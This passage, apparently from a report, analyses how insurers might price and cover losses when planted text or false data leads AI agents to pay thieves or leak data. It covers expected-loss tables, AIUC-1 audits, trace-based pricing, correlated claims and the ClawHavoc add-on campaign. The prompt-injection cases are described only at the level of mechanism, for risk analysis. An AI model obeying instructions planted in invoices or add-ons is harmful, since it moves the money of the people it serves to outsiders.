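Descriptions of AI insurance products tend to class an attack on an AI system as poor performance or a failed agent, whereas cyber cover depends on unauthorised access. Leung and colleagues suggest that, if this continues, losses from prompt injection may gradually shift from cyber insurance to AI policies. They offer this as a hypothesis to track and give two arguments against it.

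One reason is that cyber insurers have generally covered new kinds of attack, including ransomware and fraud through hacked business email, rather than leaving them to another market. The other is that many attacks on AI systems still involve stolen credentials, movement through a company's network or theft of data, all of which cyber policies already describe. They therefore expect cyber insurance to remain the main cover, with AI policies adding protection for model errors and agent failures.

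The argument about stolen credentials and data is strong for leaks, but it is weak for the wholesaler's payments because the thief stole no password and entered no network. The historical argument is harder to judge. Ransomware led to many claims on cyber policies and gave insurers a reason to write wording for them, but injection has not yet done either. Fenwick still considers cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI-related risks.

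Business Insurance's *Product combines coverage to target cyber, tech and AI-related liabilities* describes a package in which Chaucer covers cyber events and technology errors, while a separate Armilla policy covers losses from a model's behaviour "where no cyber event has occurred". Guidelines set in advance determine which policy pays. The cyber limit is $10 million and the AI limit is at least $25 million. If planted text made a client's AI agent cause $15 million of covered losses, the policyholder would collect, before any retention, $10 million if the injection counted as a cyber event and the full $15 million if it didn't.

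Any such shift will be hard to see. Chubb tells brokers that AI-driven events will look like cyber breaches, fraud losses, investigations or professional negligence, and won't be labelled as AI claims. A fall in injection claims under cyber policies could mean that companies were claiming under AI policies instead, or only that nobody had recognised the injections.

Moving to AI liability policies would help very little with stolen money. The wholesaler would do better to ask its crime insurer for a clause covering payments that its software makes because an outsider planted or altered text or data, whether or not that material contained an instruction. The clause would cover both the hidden sentence and the forged letter, and nobody would have to decide whether the thief had hacked the agent or only given it false information.

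## How can insurers price a risk with so few claims?

A crime insurer that agreed to such a clause would have to price it. Insurers usually start from past claims, and they have almost none for planted text. As of mid-2026, no detailed claims data had been published for any of the AI products that Leung and colleagues catalogued, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling their cover for less than two years. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had suffered losses linked to AI. Those losses could include ones caused by deepfakes or a chatbot's bad advice, so the survey is little help in pricing the risk of an injected payment.

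### Expected loss

An insurer without claims data can still build a price by multiplying the three numbers from the earlier formula for a year's losses: the number of planted texts an agent reads (exposures), the success rate, and the average cost of a success (severity).

Suppose a distributor larger than the wholesaler has an agent that reads 200,000 outside documents a year. One in 100,000 carries a targeted instruction, which makes two exposures a year. If each has a 2% chance of success, the distributor can expect 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. At $250,000 per successful attack, the expected loss is $10,000 a year.

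All these figures are invented, but a real insurer would know some of them much better than others. It could count the documents, estimate the success rate by testing the agent, and estimate severity from payment limits and past invoice fraud. But nobody has published a count of targeted instructions in private business mail. The table changes one figure at a time over a range that seems plausible.

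| Figure changed | Low value | Expected loss | High value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | $80,000 | $3,200 | $400,000 | $16,000 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | $2,500 | 8% | $40,000 |
| Share of documents with a targeted instruction | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |

Ten times as many planted instructions make the expected loss ten times as large. The number of planted instructions is also the least certain input, so it has the greatest effect on the price. Better tests of the agent would do little to narrow the range of possible prices.

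An insurer would also learn slowly from its own claims. If it sold 50 policies to companies like the distributor, it would have about a 13% chance of seeing no claims in the first year. A year without claims might mean that the insurer had set its price too high, or only that it was lucky.

To get from an expected loss to a premium, Trout and colleagues suggest this outline:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

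The system factor adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for the type of business. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the chance that many policyholders claim at once. With all three set at 1 and a margin of 20%, the distributor would pay $12,500. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's running costs, so the margin must also cover them.

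A sublimit lowers the premium but doesn't make it more certain. Under the wholesaler's policy terms, the insurer would pay at most $100,000 of each $250,000 loss, and its expected cost would fall from $10,000 to $4,000. If planted instructions turned out to be ten times as common as assumed, the expected cost would still rise to $40,000.

### Is the risk insurable?

Leung and colleagues judge a risk by six criteria, condensed from a 1982 list of eight. Losses should occur at random. The insurer should be able to assess their probability and size. Losses should be independent of one another, and the largest possible loss should be bounded. The insurer and the policyholder should both find the premium acceptable. The loss shouldn't result from the policyholder's intentional act or from moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured.

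They score the lethal trifecta, but not prompt injection or retrieval poisoning. The last two columns below apply the same criteria to planted instructions and planted false facts.

| Criterion | Lethal trifecta, as scored by Leung and colleagues | Planted instruction | Planted false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Partly | Mostly, since an outsider picks the time and target | Mostly, though the false fact may predate the policy |
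| Assessable | Partly | Severity yes, frequency no | Less so, because detectors often miss it |
| Independent | Yes | Doubtful where policyholders share a model | Mostly, if each company has a private collection |
| Bounded | Yes | Yes for payments, less clearly for leaks | The same, but the loss may run for longer |
| Acceptable premium | Partly | Depends on the unknown frequency | Depends on the unknown frequency |
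| No intent or moral hazard | Partly | Usually | Less often, because insiders can alter files |

The trifecta passes the independence test because each company decides how to set up its own agent. Leung and colleagues list dependence on a few model providers in a separate row, which fails the tests for independence, bounded loss and acceptable premium. Insurers can't separate these two risks so neatly for injection, because a planted instruction works only if the agent is badly configured and its model obeys the instruction, and thousands of companies may share that model.

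Leung and colleagues rely on the first criterion when they call for controls before cover. They argue that the trifecta's root cause is a design choice more than chance, so a company should first remove one of the three elements, and an insurer should check the design before setting a price. The arithmetic supports this for cheap controls. If a payment ceiling reduced the distributor's average loss from $250,000 to $80,000, the expected loss would fall by $6,800 a year. The ceiling would be worth having, with or without insurance, if it cost less than that in delays and staff time.

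The argument is weaker as a general rule. A burglary is still accidental from the owner's point of view even if the door had a poor lock. An accounts agent has to read strangers' invoices, so some risk will remain after every sensible control, and companies buy insurance to cover it. Leung and colleagues accept that insurance may still cover the resulting losses. Their advice works best as a condition of cover, much as a property insurer may require sprinklers without requiring the building to be fireproof.

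Insurers can also reward controls with lower premiums. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for good security in cyber insurance and about 40% for good engineering reports in nuclear insurance. They want insurers to give more credit for a design that keeps untrusted data from controlling the agent than for a filter that a clever attacker can get past. The largest cyber discount would take $3,125 off the distributor's $12,500 premium, a 25% cut, while the payment ceiling would reduce its expected loss by 68%. A standard discount would therefore give the distributor too little reason to install the most useful control.

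### Tests instead of a claims history

Claims data may be out of date by the time an insurer has enough of it. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete unaided has been doubling about every four months. They propose using tests in place of claims data. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails in its normal work, which gives a rough probability of failure. Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to break the system, shows how bad a failure could be. Both apply to the policyholder's current system, whereas a claims table averages over many older ones.

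The most encouraging precedent for insurers is nuclear power. Before there was much accident data, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000. Zhu makes a similar point about cyber insurance, which developed through scenarios and measures of exposure before insurers had long claims records. The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring, because criminals weren't choosing which reactors would fail, whereas thieves plant more malicious text when they find it profitable.

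The proposed split between performance evaluations and adversarial tests also suits ordinary model errors better than attacks. A performance evaluation that contains no planted text will find no injections, however vulnerable the agent is. The insurer therefore needs adversarial tests to estimate the success rate of attacks as well as their severity, and it needs to know whether that rate is per attempt. Neither kind of test can show how common planted instructions are in the documents the agent reads, for example whether one document in 100,000 carries one.

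Model providers might supply a first estimate, because they can see how often their safeguards block something. But false alarms would far outnumber real attacks. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would flag about 2,000 of the distributor's 200,000, while only two contained a targeted instruction. Someone would have to examine the flagged documents before an insurer could use the count of blocks.

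### Audits against AIUC-1

An insurer can't run all these tests on every applicant, so it may rely on a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) first issued AIUC-1, a standard for companies that build or use AI agents, in 2025. To earn a certificate, an agent has to reach set scores in standardised tests, which evaluators repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly.

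Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives: ISO 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI. (ISO here is the International Organization for Standardization, not the body that writes US insurance forms.) All three require or recommend testing, but none sets a pass mark. An underwriter learns more from the share of attacks an agent resisted than from a statement that the company tests its agent. AIUC-1's greater detail makes it more burdensome to follow and means it changes often. It also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models.

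In a full audit, auditors might first check technical safeguards, working practices and legal policies. They would report any faults, give the company time to fix them, and then check again. A company that left the faults in place could face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. The wholesaler could learn from such an audit that its agent has unlimited payment powers before a thief exploits them.

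AIUC sells insurance for the risks its standard addresses, and Rosanes describes it as a firm that both certifies and insures AI agents. The lead author of the comparison works there. Trout and colleagues disclose this, and say they judged every standard on the same points and from its published text. Doing both could make the certificate more reliable, since a company that insures a badly tested agent may have to share in the losses, but it could also have the opposite effect, because a firm that earns money from certificates and policies has a reason to pass applicants. Tests by outside evaluators reduce that concern but don't remove it.

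US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark eventually became a common requirement for insurance. This precedent shows that insurers can create a useful standard. Showing that AIUC-1 is one would require comparing losses between certified agents and similar uncertified ones, and that evidence is missing. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to start with a labour-intensive stage of frequent audits, which will teach them which controls reduce losses. A large discount for a certificate would therefore be premature.

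### Monitoring after the sale

An agent can change a lot during an annual policy. The company may connect it to a second bank account, turn off a filter or switch it to a new model. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers and cloud companies give insurers regular data on such changes, much as some car insurers collect data on driving. The data could include the model version, the agent's tool calls and the number of payments it makes. The insurer could then charge by use. If the distributor's agent read 400,000 documents instead of 200,000, its expected loss would double, assuming the same share contained injected instructions.

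Cyber insurance offers some evidence that this kind of supervision works, but Trout and colleagues make too much of it. They report that the best quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios (the share of premiums spent on claims) well below the market average. But they chose that quarter for its low loss ratios, so it was bound to beat the average, and some of those insurers were probably just lucky. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% in the economy as a whole. The survey is more useful evidence, although careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance.

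Monitoring also has a drawback for the policyholder, because payment records and tool calls can reveal who its suppliers are and what it pays them. A company might reasonably agree to share monthly totals but not the contents of its invoices. The totals would be enough to price a policy by use, but not to settle a claim.

### Pricing from an agent's actions

Xu and colleagues estimate a price for each task an agent performs, a method they call trace-economic underwriting. They argue that an insurer should price the combination of customer, task and trace, because the same model can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another.

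The software sorts every action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores each action for how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened, and how clearly the logs would connect the agent to any damage. The reversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file scores zero. The software then combines the trace's score with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate a claim. Every step uses fixed rules, which a customer or regulator can check.

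The premium then depends on the expected loss and on the worst cases:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is a margin, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for holding money in reserve for very bad outcomes. In the paper's example, a coding agent repairs a program and then changes a live database without a trial run. The method estimates a 22.1% chance of failure with $29,200 at stake, so the expected loss is $6,453. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,327. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3 and $50 for administration, the premium is $12,324.

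Hardly anyone would pay $12,324 for $29,200 of cover on one task, so the price is more useful as a warning to stop the agent before it touches the database. In the paper, a human review at a coding company costs $80 by default. The researchers therefore also tested a rule that calls for a review only when the expected saving exceeds that cost.

They used 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' work. In the simulation, the average pricing error fell from about $17,700 with one price for every customer to $569 with the trace method. One price for everyone also made low-risk customers pay $17,000 to $20,000 too much per task. Such customers would leave, and the insurer would be left with the riskiest ones. On the real traces, the review rule did better than stopping the agent whenever it used a dangerous tool:

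| Rule | Share of tasks interrupted | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never interrupt | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Interrupt every use of a dangerous tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Interrupt when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The losses in the table are estimates made by applying the paper's own rules to the traces, since no insurer had paid claims on them. Experts approved almost all of the labels they reviewed, but that shows only that the rules are reasonable. The paper doesn't estimate real claim rates for AI agents. It uses a database of 10,037 cyber incidents to check that it included the right types of loss, and 31 public cases to check the scale of the dollar amounts.

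The simulated pricing result is also weaker evidence than it appears. The simulator gave each task a hidden chance of failure and then generated the agent's actions from it, so a method that read those actions was almost certain to beat one that ignored them. On 5,000 real traces, the risk score predicted failure better than chance, but only weakly. Its AUC was 0.637, which means it ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

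Planted text poses a further problem because the method scores what the agent does without considering whether an outsider caused it. A payment to Harlow Timber and a payment to a thief would get much the same score, since both are financial transactions that are hard to reverse. An insurer could use the method to judge that an accounts agent is riskier than one that summarises reports and to estimate how much money is at stake, but not to estimate how often thieves will send the accounts agent a false invoice.

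### When many policyholders lose at once

Even a correct expected loss isn't enough to price the risk if many policyholders can suffer losses together. The distributor has about a 4% chance of at least one successful attack a year. If an insurer covers 1,000 such companies and each makes at most one claim a year, it can expect about 40 claims a year. The number of claims in a bad year depends on whether the claims are independent.

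If claims are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) is √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6. If either all the companies have a claim or none do, it is 1,000 × √(0.04 × 0.96), or about 196. The middle row of the table shows a more realistic mixture, with a 2% chance each year of a shared event that hits half of the companies, and a chance of about 3.1% that any given company has a claim in other years.

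| How claims arise | Average claims per year | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40 | 6 | Practically zero |
| Independently in most years, with a rare shared event | 40 | 66 | 2% |
| All together or not at all | 40 | 196 | 4% |

At $250,000 per claim, the insurer pays an average of $10 million a year in every row. If claims are independent, $15 million would be enough in almost any year. If all 1,000 companies fail together, the insurer owes $250 million, which is 20 years of premiums at $12,500 per company per year.

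Selling more policies helps only in the first row. With 10,000 independent companies, the standard deviation falls from about 15% of the average to 5%. If they all fail together, it stays at 490% however many there are. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the number of policyholders grows, the variance of the average claim (the square of its standard deviation) approaches

q × (1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

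where q is the chance of a shared event, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average claims per company with and without it. No amount of growth makes this disappear.

A shared event could start in the model. Trout and colleagues list planted text that spreads from agent to agent as one possible cause, though researchers have so far only demonstrated such attacks. They add that developers patch quickly and that most keep a second provider ready. A second provider helps in an outage because everybody notices when a model stops working. But an agent that pays a thief appears to be working normally, so nobody would know to switch. Some attacks also work on models from several developers.

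A widely read page could have a similar effect. If hundreds of accounts-payable agents looked up suppliers' bank details in the same public list, one altered entry could mislead all of them, whichever models they used. The losses would probably arrive over weeks, because companies pay that supplier on different days. An insurer that recognised the pattern after the first few claims could warn the other companies, so insurers have a good reason to record the source of every false account number.

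Markets for add-ons are the third route, and attackers have already used one. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security described a campaign it called ClawHavoc, in which attackers put more than 300 malicious add-ons on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. The add-ons looked like useful tools, but their instructions had users first install an extra program, which stole passwords and other data. ClawHavoc relied largely on ordinary malicious software, so an insurer would probably treat a resulting theft as a cyber loss. But an add-on can also contain instructions that an agent reads every time it performs a task. A marketplace can remove a bad add-on in minutes, but copies remain on customers' computers. Leung and colleagues found that none of the insurance products in their study yet had wording updated for a list of add-on threats that OWASP published in March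 2026.

### One event or many?

Insurers protect themselves against bad years by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurance contract often pays only for the part of an event's cost above a set amount, so the number of events can matter as much as the total loss.

Suppose one planted text makes agents at 300 insured companies pay thieves, and each company loses $250,000. The insurer owes $75 million. Its reinsurer has agreed to cover up to $50 million of losses above $10 million from any single event.

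| How the contract treats the losses | Reinsurer pays | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|
| One event | $50 million | $25 million |
| 300 events | $0 | $75 million |

Here the insurer wants the 300 companies' losses to count as one event, while the reinsurer wants them to count as 300. The insurer also had a reason to argue for a single loss in the wholesaler's dispute over its five payments. An insurer could therefore argue that a common cause made five payments by one agent a single loss, while its reinsurer argued that the same cause didn't make the losses of 300 companies a single event.

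Contracts use phrases such as "related, repeated or continuing acts", which Trout and colleagues say courts have struggled with. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the World Trade Center's two towers were one event or two. Courts often consider whether losses happened close together in time and place. Those tests suit a fire or a storm, but a planted text has no useful location and may cause losses for months.

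Trout and colleagues suggest naming the unifying factor in the contract, for example by saying whether errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss. For an attack that uses planted text, "the same planted text" would be a narrow factor, because a thief who changes a few words might create a new event. "The same weakness in a model" is so broad that it could combine losses caused by unrelated thieves over a whole year. "The same text or close copies of it, within 30 days of the first loss" would be easier to apply, although the parties would still need to recover the text.

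### Limits, pools and public backstops

Insurers now deal with accumulation mainly through low limits and exclusions. If all 1,000 companies failed together, a $100,000 sublimit would reduce the insurer's cost from $250 million to $100 million. The insurer could also cap its total payment for any one event at, say, $30 million. But each company would then receive only $30,000, and it couldn't know in advance how much cover it had, because that would depend on how many other companies suffered the same attack.

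Trout and colleagues think excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model is workable for now. The exclusion would control accumulation from outages and from errors that appear in thousands of products at once. But it could also remove most of the cover for planted text, because a model that obeys an instruction in a stranger's invoice has arguably failed, and every model does so occasionally. An insurer that wants to cover injection would need to state that the exclusion doesn't apply to injection, or applies only when one text affects more than a stated number of companies.

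Leung and colleagues compare several remedies that go beyond a single policy. The table lists their objections and others specific to planted text.

| Remedy | How it would help | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation promised by model providers | Moves some of the cost to the company that controls the model | Providers won't accept unlimited liability, and standard terms haven't covered planted text |
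| Using more than one model provider | Makes policyholders' losses less alike | Some attacks work on several models |
| A mutual insurer or pool owned by its members | Members share losses and can insist on controls | Members with similar agents may all suffer the same attack |
| A reinsurance pool | Spreads a shared loss over many insurers | It is hard to define which companies and losses belong in it |
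| Catastrophe bonds | Investors bear part of a very large loss | Nobody has agreed on a measurable event that would trigger payment |
| A government backstop | Pays when private money runs out | Insurers and companies may take less care, and taxpayers bear the cost |

One advantage of a mutual is that its members can inspect one another. Trout and colleagues cite the US nuclear industry, where operators formed a mutual and an inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident, and serious incidents then declined sharply. They propose a similar mutual for the companies that develop the most advanced models. A mutual for wholesalers could require every member to phone suppliers to confirm new bank details, but it would concentrate companies with the same software and similar invoices in one pool, and it would still need reinsurance from outside the trade.

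Catastrophe bonds are a poor way to cover losses from planted text. Investors in these bonds lose some of their money if a defined event occurs, such as an earthquake above a certain strength. For AI, the obvious trigger is an outage at a model provider, but an agent following planted text can empty bank accounts while the provider's service is working normally, and the bond would then pay nothing. If the bond instead paid according to insurers' total claims, investors would have to trust claims that are hard to prove. Even in the cyber market, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

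The case for a government backstop rests on much larger disasters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, which held up construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and want governments to help with larger ones. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to come last, because no AI event has yet caused losses large enough to force governments to create one.

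On present evidence, planted text alone doesn't justify anything beyond ordinary reinsurance. The best-documented theft was worth about $200,000 at most, and the hypothetical case in which all 1,000 companies fail together costs $250 million. That could bankrupt a small insurer, but ordinary reinsurance can cover losses of that size if the contract defines the event clearly.
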